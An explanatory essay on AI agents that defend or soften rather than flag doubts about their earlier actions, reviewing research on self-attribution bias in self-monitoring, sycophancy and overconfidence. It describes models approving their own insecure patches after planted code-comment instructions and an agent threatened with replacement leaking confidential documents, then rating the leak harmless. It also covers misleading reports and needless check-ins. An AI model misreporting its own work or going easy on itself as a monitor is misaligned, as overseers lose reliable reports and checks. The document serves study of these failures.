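# When AI agents should raise doubts about their own earlier actions instead of defending them

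## Doubting and defending an earlier action

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to run commands, edit files, send messages and submit forms. It often takes many steps in a row with nobody watching. Agents get some of these actions wrong, and asking the agent may be the quickest way for its principal, the person or organisation it works for, to find out. The agent can raise a doubt, which means telling the principal that an action it has taken or is about to take may be wrong. Or it can justify itself, which means interpreting the evidence or choosing its words so that the action looks better than the evidence allows. Self-justification here refers to a pattern in what a model writes, without implying anything about feelings or intent.

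An invented case shows how doubting an earlier action differs from defending it. A small software company asks an agent to tell its 400 customers next year's subscription price. The agent finds a price of $480 in a shared folder and emails it to all of them. An hour later, while updating the website, it opens a second price list, two days newer than the first, that lists $540. Neither file is marked as approved. If $540 is right and the company honours the email, it loses $60 per customer, or $24,000 over the year. If the second file is an abandoned draft, the email was fine.

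### How the record shapes what comes next

A language model by itself only continues text. A developer makes it an agent by wrapping it in a program that runs a loop. On each pass, called a turn, the program sends the model its context, a text that contains the principal's instructions and a record of what has happened so far. The model writes either a message or a request to use a tool. The program carries out any request and appends the result to the context, and the model runs again on the longer text. Many models also write a chain of thought, which is reasoning that comes before an answer or action. It shows some of how the model reached an action but may leave out things that drove it. Some systems also drop the chain of thought from later turns, so the agent's record shows what it did but not its reasoning at the time.

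So the agent's knowledge that it sent the price email comes from its context. When the second file arrives, that context already contains $480 in the first price list, the email, and perhaps a summary for the manager. All of this influences what the model writes about the new file. This is mostly useful, because an agent that lost track of its own emails could not correct them.

An agent's record of its earlier actions can also lead to new mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), a study of models performing long runs of simple steps, describes a feedback loop in which past errors in a model's context lead to more errors. Performance improved when the researchers kept only the most recent turns in context, but that is only an option when older turns no longer matter, and in the price case they still do. Prompting the model to check its own work did not fully fix the problem.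 According to the summary in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), the loop does not depend on a model's size, but it disappears when the model reasons before answering. The tasks were things like looking up words and keeping a running sum, so the results show that errors in the record can cause further errors, but not that an agent will defend a flawed email.

Asking an agent to judge its own work is convenient and has become ordinary practice. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) describes coding agents that review their own proposed changes, assistants that decide whether their next tool action is safe, and pipelines in which a model approves its own output before a user sees it. A follow-up question in the same conversation is simple to build and saves computation, because the system has already processed the history. The agent also has the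 details available. But models tend to rate an action as safer or more correct when the conversation presents it as their own, which is the bias named in the paper's title.

### Four answers to the manager

Suppose the manager now asks whether the price email went out all right.

The agent could raise the doubt by reporting that it emailed 400 customers a price of $480, that a newer file has $540, that it cannot tell which is approved, and that it has paused the website update and sent no correction. Reading this takes the manager about a minute, and the manager can then decide whether to check with finance, send a correction, or honour the lower price. Holding back the correction matters as much as raising the doubt, because a second email would be based on the same unsettled evidence.

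It could defend the email, replying that $480 came from the official price list and that the other file looks like a draft. This might be correct. If the second file had "draft" in its header, or an older message from finance confirmed $480, the agent would be right to stand by the email, and the manager would want to know. Without such evidence, the answer is self-justification, and the manager, hearing only a confident answer, has no reason to check. The agent can test its answer by imagining that it had found both files before sending anything. If it would have taken the newer file seriously then, it is calling the file a draft now because it has already sent the email.

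A third possibility is that the agent softens the contradiction. It confirms that the email went out and adds that some minor inconsistencies between pricing documents may be worth tidying up. Both statements are roughly true, but the manager still does not learn that the inconsistency affects a price 400 people have already received. This answer is harder to catch than a flat defence, because the agent can later point to the sentence that mentioned the problem.

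Finally, the agent could apologise without checking, saying that it sent the wrong price, takes full responsibility and will email everyone the right one. It would then be admitting to an error it hasn't confirmed, even though the apology sounds like the opposite of defensiveness. If $480 turns out to be the approved price, the first email was right and the correction will introduce an error. The manager also still won't know how the two files relate, which was the question the agent needed to answer.

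### Before, during and after the action

The value of raising a doubt depends on when the agent raises it. Before the email goes out, the manager can settle a question about the price with one reply, which can prevent the whole problem. But the agent also has the least evidence at that point. In the example, it had seen one price list and no sign of trouble, so it would have been asking out of general caution, and an agent that asks for that reason alone will ask about nearly everything.

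When evidence against an earlier action appears during the task, part of the harm can still be avoided. If the agent had sent the emails in batches of 50 and found the second file after the third batch, it could have stopped with 150 customers to write to again and 250 not yet emailed. But stopping means abandoning a course of action that is recorded, in the agent's own notes, as settled and going well.

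After acting, an agent has the most evidence about whether it made a mistake, but the fewest ways to correct it. It can restore a file it changed if a copy survives, but it cannot unsend an email. A late doubt still helps if it reaches the manager before customers begin to pay, though it helps less with each day. An agent that explains its errors very well, but only when somebody asks, therefore misses the earlier chances to raise them.

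### What the agent believes and what it reports

Here, an agent's belief means the estimate that guides what it does. If the agent tells the manager that the $480 email was correct but then puts $540 on an invoice it is asked to draw up, the invoice is better evidence of its belief than what it told the manager.

An agent may therefore give an unduly favourable answer because its judgement went wrong or because its report misstates a sound judgement. In the first case, it treats the second file as a draft in everything it does and accurately reports that it sees the file that way. The social psychologists Tavris and Aronson make a similar distinction about people in *What's Worse Than Lying to Others?* They argue that people justify themselves without being aware of it, which differs from consciously lying or making excuses to save face. They think self-justification is more dangerous because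 it keeps people from noticing that they were wrong.

The manager reads the same sentence in both cases, but the remedies differ. Training a model to report candidly does little good if the estimate it reports is already skewed. Having a model review the two files and the email in a new conversation, without the history in which the agent sent it, may correct the judgement, but it won't make the original agent more candid. Sometimes the chain of thought shows which problem is present, for instance when it mentions the conflict between the files but the reply to the manager omits it. If the chain of thought doesn't mention the conflict, both explanations remain possible.

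### Sycophancy and its apparent opposite

Research on how models handle disagreement has mostly been about sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or please the user at the expense of accuracy. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) traces the idea to Ajeya Cotra's 2021 description of people who will do whatever makes you happy in the short term. It credits Sharma and colleagues with the now common definition, in which a sycophantic model favors answers that match the user's beliefs over truthful ones.

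Self-justification looks like the reverse of sycophancy, since a sycophantic model drops its position too easily and a self-justifying one clings to it. In the price example, if the manager writes angrily that the price was wrong, a sycophantic agent may apologize at once, while a self-justifying one may argue. If the manager writes that the email looked great, both may offer the same reassurance, and you can't tell from that reply alone whether the agent was agreeing with the manager or protecting its own work. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to vary who holds the view while keeping the evidence fixed.

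The two may be related. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) argues that models revise their answers in light of whatever their context contains, which is generally useful, and that sycophancy about facts occurs when they give a user's bare assertion more weight than it deserves. On that account, an agent could also give too much weight to its own earlier statements, since they are part of the context too. *Beyond Sycophancy* (Wang and Koch, 2026) found a similar effect: models adopted a position more often when the prompt labelled it their own earlier answer, though much less so in newer models. The paper says that "Proximity, ownership, and headcount are not forms of evidence". It mainly used moral dilemmas that have no correct answer, so its results are evidence about what changes a model's judgement, but not about how often the change produces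 a factual error.

In both faults, something other than the evidence sways the agent's judgement. In one it is who is asking, and in the other it is who took the action, but neither affects whether the price was $480.

### Human biases, and a warning about causes

In the 1950s, the psychologist Leon Festinger coined the term "cognitive dissonance" for the tension people feel when they hold two inconsistent thoughts or act against their own attitudes. As Tavris and Aronson explain, a smoker who knows that smoking kills must either quit or decide that it isn't so harmful. The tension is strongest when the conflict threatens a person's view of themselves as competent or decent.

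Commitment bias leads people to put more into a failing course of action because they started it. A sales director who had sent the $480 email might go on to print brochures with that price. Choice-supportive bias affects memory and evaluation, leading people to overrate an option they chose relative to those they rejected. The same director might later recall the first price list as the obviously authoritative one.

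One dispute shows why it is risky to read a model's defence of its email in these terms. *Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote essays for or against Vladimir Putin and then rated him, with an instruction to disregard the essay. The model still rated him more favourably after writing a positive essay than after writing a negative one. When the prompt told the model that it could freely choose which essay to write, the gap between the two groups' ratings grew from about 3.2 standard deviations to 4.2. In classical dissonance theory, free choice makes people feel responsible for an act, so the researchers took the increase as a sign of something functionally like a self. They also considered a simpler explanation, a "context window effect", in which favourable text makes further favourable text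 more likely, but argued that it could not explain the influence of choice.

Cummins and colleagues objected in a commentary, *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*. They showed that an essay's slant moved GPT-4o's ratings regardless of who wrote it, and pointed out that seemingly irrelevant features of a prompt can drastically change a model's answers. In their *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), Lehr and colleagues answered that they had claimed only that the model mimicked dissonance, not that it was sentient, and offered new data against the objection. The human benchmark is also now in doubt. The Association for Psychological Science, in *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, describes a test with nearly 4,900 participants in 39 laboratories. Writing an essay against their own view shifted people's attitudes,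 but having a choice about writing it made no difference.

This large study could not find the influence of choice in humans, so finding it in GPT-4o is weak evidence of a humanlike cause. Capraro (2026) makes the general point in *LLMorphism* that similar language does not imply a similar cognitive architecture. The price email can be explained without wounded pride, since several pages of context in which $480 is the price might be enough to make the next paragraph favor $480. Likewise, the effusive apology does not prove remorse or even understanding.

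### Too little doubt and too much

An agent that never doubts its own actions is dangerous. It will send the wrong price, update the website to match, and tell the manager that all is well. Constant doubt fails too. If the agent asks for approval before each of the 400 emails and ends every report with a warning that the price may be wrong, the manager will start approving without reading. When the second file turns up, the warning about it will look like the 400 requests before it. Constant doubt also misinforms the manager, because it presents well-supported work as shaky, so the manager can't tell which work actually is.

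Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, treats excessive caution as a risk just as real as harm. The faults it lists include both checking in more than necessary on simple agentic tasks and taking actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm.

Developers also can't simply set a model halfway between doubting and defending its earlier actions. Shapira and colleagues measured how often models switched to an answer that conflicted with their own. When a user proposed the answer, Claude Opus 5 switched 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 switched 78% of the time, which makes Opus 5 look far less sycophantic. But when the answer came from a source described as trustworthy, Opus 5 still switched only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. On half the questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the proposed one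 was right, so Opus 5 was sometimes failing to accept a correction. An agent with the same disposition might resist a manager who wrongly insisted on $540, but also keep defending $480 after finance had confirmed the newer file.

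## Self-attribution bias in models that review their own work

When the manager asks whether the price email went out all right, the question comes in the same conversation in which the agent sent it. In a paper released in March 2026, Dipika Khullar and Jack Hopkins of MATS, a research training programme, and Rowan Wang and Fabien Roger of Anthropic tested whether that alone changes the answer. They asked models to rate the same action and changed only how the conversation presented it.

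### Three ways to ask for a rating

A chat model reads a conversation as a series of turns, each marked as the user's or the assistant's, and the assistant's turns are the model's own. In the baseline format, the action appeared in the user's turn of a new conversation, as a proposal for the model to rate. In the previous-turn format, the action was in an earlier assistant turn, and the user then asked for the rating. In the same-turn format, the model produced the action and its rating in a single response. For the price email, the baseline would be pasting it into a new chat, the previous-turn format would be the manager's question an hour later, and the same-turn format would be a draft with "confidence: 9 out of 10" at the bottom.

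The researchers also varied who wrote the action. The model rated either something it had written itself (on-policy) or something another model or a person had written (off-policy). An off-policy action can still appear in the assistant's turn, because a developer can put text there and have the model continue as if it had written it, which is called prefilling. The design therefore separates who wrote the text from whose turn it appears in, which normally go together.

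Two of the datasets came from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems from GitHub. In the first, models wrote a patch (a set of changes to the code) and rated its correctness from 0 to 10, and the project's own tests determined whether it worked. The researchers chose problems that a weaker model had failed to solve, so that models would have plausible wrong patches to judge. In the second, the researchers planted comments in the code, written to look like a maintainer's notes, with instructions to use unsafe practices such as insecure shell commands or database queries open to attack. They kept only the patches in which the model had followed these instructions, then asked the model how risky the patch was and whether to approve it. Every one of these patches had a security hole, so any approval was a mistake.

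Two more datasets concerned computer use. One had 200 written scenarios, half of them phishing or scam emails, and was entirely off-policy. The other was an on-policy simulation in which an assistant managing a company's email is threatened with replacement and can forward confidential documents to outsiders. Simpler tests used ethical dilemmas and multiple-choice questions. The paper reports ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but its list has eleven names. The newest are GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both from August 2025.

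### What happened to the ratings

The main measure for code correctness is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen passing patch has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation of the two groups gives 1.

In the baseline format, ratings of on-policy patches scored 0.99, which means they put about one pair in a hundred in the wrong order. The previous-turn format lowered the score to 0.92 and the same-turn format lowered it to 0.89, or about 8 and 11 wrong pairs in a hundred. When the patches came from a different model, the score stayed at 0.99 in both of these formats.

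The loss came mainly from inflated ratings of failing patches. When GPT-5 rated its own code, its ratings rose more for failing patches than for passing ones, which narrowed the gap between them. Raising every rating equally would have done less damage because it would have kept their order the same.

On the insecure patches, a model in one setting was five times more likely to approve code that followed a planted instruction. Approvals rose most in the previous-turn format, but the same-turn format had done worse on correctness, so neither format is reliably safer. The most extreme cases came from the email simulation, where Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a real disclosure of confidential documents 9 or 10 for risk in the baseline format and 0 when the disclosure appeared as its own action. Large reversals in the opposite direction were 5 to 10 times rarer, though noise alone should have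 produced both about equally often.

Most shifts are much smaller than that. *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, an earlier version of the study, reports that after a forced click on a phishing link, models rated the click 20% less risky than when they judged it in isolation. The later computer-use analysis left out cases in which a model refused to accept that it had taken the harmful action, or substituted a safer one, so the published shifts describe only cases in which the model accepted the action as its own. In some of the excluded cases, the model may have been objecting to the action, which is what a principal would want.

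Khullar and colleagues varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do when rating the risk of code and found no consistent change in the bias. The bias sometimes weakened with longer reasoning, perhaps because a long stretch of new text makes the exchange less like the one in which the model wrote the code.

Gabriel Wu questioned the ratings in the comments on *Self attribution bias when AI monitors go easy on themselves*, the team's summary on the forum LessWrong. Almost every model seemed to give GPT-5's patches worse scores than those of GPT-5 nano, a smaller model. Wu wondered whether the problems were too easy or the ratings mostly noise, though he didn't think this made the main result less interesting. This pattern is hard to reconcile with a baseline AUROC of 0.99, and the direction of the effect is better supported than the exact figures.

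### A blocking threshold that fails in use

A developer who wants a model to check its own actions will probably first test the checker on a fixed set of examples that the model didn't write. The bias is usually weakest under those conditions, so the checker can do well on the test and still fail in use.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has a model rate the risk of each action from 0 to 10 and blocks anything rated 6 or above. It tests the system on 100 harmful and 900 harmless actions from another model. The rater gives 60 of the harmful actions an 8 or higher, 20 a 7, 15 a 6, and 5 a lower rating, so the system blocks 95 of them. The system also blocks 10 harmless actions, and the rater gives another 20 harmless actions a 4 or 5, just below the threshold.

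The company then lets the model rate its own actions in the conversation where it took them. Suppose the ratings of harmful actions fall by two points and those of harmless actions don't change. The 7s become 5s and the 6s become 4s, so 35 more harmful actions get through.

| Blocking rule and source of the actions (invented numbers) | Harmful actions let through, of 100 | Harmless actions blocked, of 900 |
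|---|---|---|
| Block at 6, another model's actions | 5 | 10 |
| Block at 6, the model's own actions | 40 | 10 |
| Block at 4, the model's own actions | 5 | 30 |

Lowering the threshold to 4 catches the harmful actions again but triples the number of harmless actions blocked. With a lower AUROC, the ratings of harmful and harmless actions overlap more, so changing the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. The company also has no reason to change the threshold, because its test still puts the number of misses at 5.

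### Stating the author and showing the action

Telling a model that an action is its own does not seem to be enough to produce the bias. Khullar and colleagues kept the baseline format for the insecure patches and added a statement that the model had written the patch, a statement that another model had, or nothing. For any given model, the average ratings in these three conditions typically stayed within half a point of each other on the ten-point scale. When the patch instead appeared in the model's own earlier turn, with no statement about who wrote it, the risk ratings fell well below that range.

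These results rule out several explanations for the gap. It can't come from a model preferring its own style, since the patch is the same in every format. It also can't come just from the baseline prompt inviting harsher ratings, because another model's patches would then show an equal gap, and in the coding tests they mostly don't. Ordinary sycophancy towards the user doesn't explain it either, because a model that wants to reassure a user about a patch in the assistant's turn should do so just as much when another model secretly wrote the patch.

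Wu asked whether models go easier on themselves than on others. To account for some models writing better code, he proposed taking two models and comparing the average of their ratings of each other with the average of their ratings of themselves, so that the same two raters and writers appear on both sides. He was particularly interested in the previous-turn format because it is also used to train models to make confessions. After seeing the team's plots, he concluded that models do go easier on themselves. In the baseline format, though, they showed little leniency towards their own patches. So for code, the effect is generally large only when the model wrote the text and the text appears in the model's own turn. In the 200 computer-use scenarios, however, the ratings shifted even though somebody else wrote all the actions.

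A newer experiment, *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), complicates the result about labels. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each picked 20 story elements from a pool of 200 one-sentence descriptions. The models then rated such selections from 1 to 7 for qualities like coherence and originality. None of them had written the descriptions, so they couldn't recognize their own selections by writing style. Changing the label from "another language model" to "your own selection" raised the average rating from about 4.5 to 4.9, regardless of the selection's true source, and all ten models gave higher ratings under the "your own selection" label.

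The two findings conflict less than they seem to. A rise of 0.4 on a scale from 1 to 7 is about 7% of the range, and the half point that Khullar and colleagues regarded as small is 5% of their scale's range. Labels probably have a modest effect, which looks negligible next to the effect of placing the work in the model's own turn. Ratings of a story's promise may also be easier to sway than ratings of code with a security hole. Chae and colleagues didn't move the selections into the assistant's turn, so their experiment doesn't show whether newer models still have the larger effect.

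The mechanism is unknown. A reader on LessWrong asked how much of the effect comes from the action appearing in the context twice and how much from the steps that led up to it, and the experiments don't separate these. The bias persisted when the researchers removed the reasoning that preceded an action, which limits the second explanation. A model doesn't need to see its earlier reasoning to rate the result favorably.

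The uncertainty about cause matters to AI oversight researchers, some of whom worry about collusion, in which a monitor deliberately covers for another copy of itself. A monitor that approves its own insecure patch looks much the same from outside. Khullar and colleagues think it very unlikely that the models they tested were scheming, and conclude that a collusion-like failure may not be decisive evidence of scheming. Such failures can still occur when scheming has been ruled out.

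### Self-preference and the self-correction blind spot

Researchers had already found that models favour their own writing, a tendency called self-preference. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarise news articles, then choose between their own summaries and those of other models or people without being told the source. The models disproportionately favoured their own. GPT-4 could pick out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. When the researchers trained models to get better or worse at this, their self-preference strengthened or weakened accordingly. Swapping the source labels made GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 prefer whichever summary was labelled as their own, but only on one of the two news datasets.

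Self-preference is a choice between different texts, so a model may favour its own text because it is better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) separates this legitimate preference from the harmful kind, in which a model favours an objectively worse answer. Much of the self-preference of capable models was legitimate, although stronger models showed more harmful bias when they had got the answer wrong. In the part of their experiment without labels, Chae and colleagues found that seven of ten models gave their own selections higher average ratings. The preference disappeared once they accounted for how good the selections were and how strict each judge was, and excluded two models that put at least 81% of their ratings for each quality on two neighbouring scores. Measurements of self-attribution bias avoid this problem because they compare two ratings of the same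 action.

The self-correction blind spot is closer to self-attribution bias. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed the same mistake, such as 1 + 1 = 3, either in the user's message or in the model's own answer, and let the model continue. The blind spot is one minus the model's success rate after its own mistake divided by its success rate after the user's. If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time after a user's mistake and 20% of the time after the same mistake in its own answer, its blind spot is 1 − 20/80, or 75%. The average was 64.5% across 14 open models that don't reason before answering. The models had the knowledge to correct the mistake, since they did so when it came from the user.

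Because Tsui planted these mistakes, 64.5% is not an estimate of how often models miss their own. Models also made mistakes naturally and left them uncorrected. When the same mistakes came from an outside source, the models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. That is a lower limit on the share they could have caught themselves, and they may have been unable to catch the rest.

Reasoning had different effects in the two studies. Tsui found that models trained to reason had a small or even negative blind spot, and that adding the word "Wait" after the mistake cut the blind spot of other models by 89.3%. Tsui traces the problem to training examples in which the assistant almost never corrects itself. Khullar and colleagues found no consistent gain from extra reasoning. A plausible explanation is that "Wait" gets a model to start checking, whereas a model that has to rate its patch has already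 been told to check and judges it too favourably. An agent could have either problem. In the price case, it might never look back at the email when it opens the second file, or it might look back and conclude that the email was fine.

Tsui also offers a possible mechanism. In two small models, internal activity at the point of a mistake differed consistently depending on whether the mistake was in the user's turn or the model's own. Pushing that activity towards the pattern for a user's mistake made the models correct more of their own mistakes. This shows that the turn itself can matter inside a model, but the experiment varied only the turn, so it can't explain why the bias in rating code grows when the model actually wrote the code.

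### Whether "self-sycophancy" is a good name

In their appendix, Khullar and colleagues use the term "self-sycophancy" for some of the simpler tests. On multiple-choice questions, a model rates every option, picks one, and rates them all again. If any option's rating would rise by the same amount if it were shown as the chosen answer, the cause is anchoring, a general pull towards whatever is already on the page. The researchers call it self-sycophancy when the rating of the option the model actually chose rises by more than the others' ratings would have.

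They also apply the term to ratings of essays that somebody else wrote, but the results are weak. Only three of the ten models shifted in their own favour on average, and the largest of these shifts was 0.74 points, for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The other seven became more critical, by as much as 2.42 points for Gemma 3 27B. The main text nevertheless reports that self-favouring shifts were more common than self-critical ones, which could fit these averages if the self-critical shifts were larger.

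"Self-attribution bias" describes what the experiment changed without suggesting a motive. Calling the bias "sycophancy" is partly accurate, since in both cases something other than the evidence sways the judgement, but sycophancy involves agreeing with another person, and here there isn't one. Calling it sycophancy could also lead a developer to expect that training a model to stand up to users would fix the bias, when such training might just as easily make the model defend its own patch more firmly.

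### Reviewing the action in a fresh context

The study is limited by its simple prompts and datasets, and it includes few situations in which a model took a seriously harmful action on its own. It doesn't cover long tasks with many turns or systems that condense a long record into a summary. An hour of work built on the $480 price might strengthen the bias, but a summary might weaken it by replacing the agent's own words. No replication on 2026 models appears to have come out yet.

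Khullar and colleagues recommend fresh-context review, which means moving the transcript and the action into a new context for the model to judge. Their baseline supports this, since the same models sorted their own patches almost perfectly in that format. Fresh-context review takes more resources than a follow-up question.

The reviewer is also limited to the information it is given. With only the price email, it has nothing to check $480 against. If it also gets the first price list, it will approve the price, since the two agree. It needs the second list as well, and any message from finance that settles which list is current. If the agent chooses what to pass on, its selection may reintroduce the bias. Passing on the whole transcript avoids that, but the transcript includes the agent's own arguments, which may persuade the reviewer too.

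In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) tested review in a fresh session, where the reviewer sees only the finished work. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed 30 programs, documents and scripts with five planted errors each. Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of findings that were real. Fresh-session review scored 28.6%, a single review in the original session 27.1%, and a repeated review in the original session 21.7%. Only the advantage over the repeated review held up across runs. Song withdrew further claims made in the paper's first version after finding that the records of one run might not be genuine model output. The fresh sessions were also in English and the others in Korean, so the difference in language could explain some of the remaining advantage.

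A reviewer without the history may be worse at finding some kinds of errors. The original session found 18% of errors about whether the work would function in its intended setting, while the fresh session found 13%, though Song didn't test whether that gap was more than chance. A fresh reviewer that was also given the original request scored 23.8% overall, no higher than without it.

A fresh reviewer can also make good work worse, at least when it has to produce a new version and can't test it. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, gave reviewers 116 programming problems with a draft solution and let them rewrite the draft but not run it. When GPT-5.5 reviewed its own drafts, it repaired 21 and broke 6, raising the share that passed from 71.6% to 84.5%. Claude Opus 4.7 repaired 3 of its own and broke 3, so its pass rate stayed at 91.4%. Its cost per problem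 rose from about 23 to 39 cents, and the time from 86 to 136 seconds. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's drafts, it repaired 3 and broke 13. The study didn't compare these reviews with ones done in the original conversation, so its figures don't measure self-attribution bias.

A new context also doesn't make a model a good judge of whether its work succeeded. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) compares coding agents' estimates of success with their actual results. GPT-5.2 Codex succeeded on 35% of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 on 27% and Gemini 3 Pro on 22%. For all three, the estimates were too high before the work started, when a review agent looked at the finished patch, and even when the review was adversarial. Part of a model's confidence in a broken patch therefore doesn't depend on whose turn the patch is in, and a reviewer needs outside evidence to correct that part,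 such as a failing test or a message from finance.

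## How models respond when an earlier answer is challenged

A failing test or a message from finance helps only if the agent gives it the right weight. An agent might keep defending its $480 figure after good evidence against it arrives, or drop the figure because somebody sounded doubtful. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) found both faults in the same models. The paper is a preprint, mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, and a later version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026 as *Competing biases underlie overconfidence and underconfidence in LLMs*.

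In the preprint's main experiment, models answered two-option questions about the latitude of cities, such as whether Ban Pa Sak is at 16.8 or 25.3 degrees. In a second prompt, the researchers told the model that another language model had answered the same question, and gave that adviser's accuracy as anything from 50% to 100%. The adviser was fictional, and the researchers chose whether its answer agreed with the model's, disagreed, or was missing. They also either left the model's first answer in the conversation or replaced it with "xx". The model then gave a final answer, which could differ from its first.

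Comparing a model's responses when its first answer is visible and when it is hidden isolates the effect of seeing that answer. This experiment can't be done on humans, because they remember what they answered.

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. The researchers measured the models' confidence by reading the probabilities of the two options at the point where the answer appears, rather than by asking the models how sure they were. They then used 40,000 other questions to rescale these probabilities to roughly match how often the model was right.

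### How far confidence should move

Bayes' rule gives the correct change in confidence when you know how reliable the advice is. Suppose the agent is 70% sure that $480 is the approved price, and the only alternative is $540. A colleague who is right about prices 80% of the time says it is $540. In 100 cases like this, $480 is right in 70, and the colleague wrongly says $540 in 14 of them. In the other 30, $540 is right, and the colleague says so in 24. $480 is therefore right in 14 of the 38 cases where the colleague says $540, so the agent's confidence in $480 should fall to about 37%. If the colleague had said $480, that price would be right in 56 of 62 cases, and the agent's confidence should rise to about 90%.

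In general, with two options, if the agent's confidence is p and the colleague's accuracy is q, the agent's confidence after a disagreement should be p(1 − q) / [p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q]. This is above one half whenever p is greater than q, so the agent should keep its answer if its confidence is higher than the colleague's accuracy and switch if it is lower.

| Confidence in $480, starting from 70% | No advice | Colleague says $540 | Colleague says $480 |
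|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 70% | 37% | 90% |
| An agent that holds on (invented) | 90% | 65% | 97% |
| An agent that overreacts (invented) | 70% | 10% | 90% |

The agent that holds on still favours $480 when it should have switched to $540. The one that overreacts is right to switch, but it is now 90% sure of $540 when it should be 63% sure. As a result, it may email 400 customers a correction when it ought to check with finance. If the agent had started out 90% sure of $480, it should still have been 69% sure after the colleague's objection, but overreacting could have made it switch.

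### Both faults in one model

Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, changed its first answer 32.5% of the time when that answer was hidden from it and 13.1% of the time when the answer was shown. When an adviser gave no answer, the model never changed an answer it was shown. Showing the answer also raised the model's confidence by about 21 percentage points, though it added no new information. Kumaran and colleagues identify this as a choice-supportive bias like the one in people.

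Opposing advice had too much influence. When the model couldn't see its first answer, which ruled out choice-supportive bias, opposing advice lowered its confidence on average 2.58 times as much as it should have under Bayes' rule, while agreeing advice raised it about 1.1 times as much as it should have. By the rule above, the model should have kept its answer against an adviser with 50%, 60% or 70% accuracy whenever its own confidence was higher than the adviser's accuracy. It kept its answer more often than not only when its confidence was above 77%, 92% and 96% respectively. An adviser with 50% accuracy on a two-option question is no better than a coin toss, so its disagreement should have had no effect.

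| Model | Answers changed after opposing advice, first answer hidden | Answers changed after opposing advice, first answer visible | Fall in confidence as a multiple of the correct fall, first answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% | 2.58 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% | 3.40 |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% | 2.44 |
| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% | not measurable |

OpenAI doesn't release the o1-preview probabilities needed for the last column. A fifth model, DeepSeek 7B, changed its answer more often when the adviser agreed with it than when the adviser disagreed, so the researchers didn't analyze it further.

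The same model can hold on to its answers and also cave when challenged. GPT-4o changed 0.7% of its answers when it could see its answer and got no advice, but 83.8% when the adviser disagreed. The two biases can also cancel out. When Gemma 3 27B could see its answer and the adviser disagreed, its average confidence was within one percentage point of the correct level, because one error raised it about as much as the other lowered it. A developer who tested only that situation would have wrongly concluded that the model weighs criticism well.

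The researchers tested several explanations for the choice-supportive bias. In an easy task where they replaced some of the model's answers with wrong ones, it changed 74.5% of the wrong answers but only 8.8% of its own, so it wasn't simply copying the answer it could see. The bias also persisted when the prompt contained all the information the model needed, so it didn't depend on recalling facts from training. But it disappeared when the prompt attributed the first answer to another language model. That resembles self-attribution bias, although in the code-rating experiments a label had little effect by itself. The new prompt also stated that the other model's accuracy was unknown, which could have made the model more willing to change the answer regardless of who had given it.

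The Bayesian benchmark is also flawed because it assumes that the adviser's mistakes are unrelated to the model's, although both were described in the prompt as trained on the same dataset. If two models tend to make the same mistakes, disagreement from the more accurate one should lower the other's confidence further than the formula does, so some of the measured overreaction might be reasonable. Shared mistakes can't justify the reaction to an adviser whose accuracy was no better than chance.

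In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) tested nine newer models by planting an answer to a moral question that the model gave only a minority of the time, then asking the question again without any pushback. The models switched from the planted answer about half as often as fresh answers would have, and about 40% as often when a written explanation came with it. But when a user voiced the opposite opinion, an explanation reduced the shift in answers by only about 3 percentage points on average. An agent that has explained its price in a summary may therefore be less likely to reconsider it unprompted, but still likely to drop it when somebody objects.

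### Right answers lost and wrong answers repaired

In sycophancy research, it is usually the user who challenges the model's answer. Sharma and colleagues described the problem early on in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) credits them with tracing changed answers to a training signal that rewards agreeable answers over correct ones. That signal comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), RLHF increases sycophancy when agreeable answers are overrepresented among the highest-scoring answers the model would have written before that training.

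Sycophancy doesn't fully explain why models change their answers when challenged. Kumaran and colleagues point out that it should make a model overweight agreement as well as disagreement, but their models barely overweighted agreement. Shapira and colleagues told models that only an independent grader, not the user, would see the answer. A user's false claim still influenced the answer about as much as when the user would see it.

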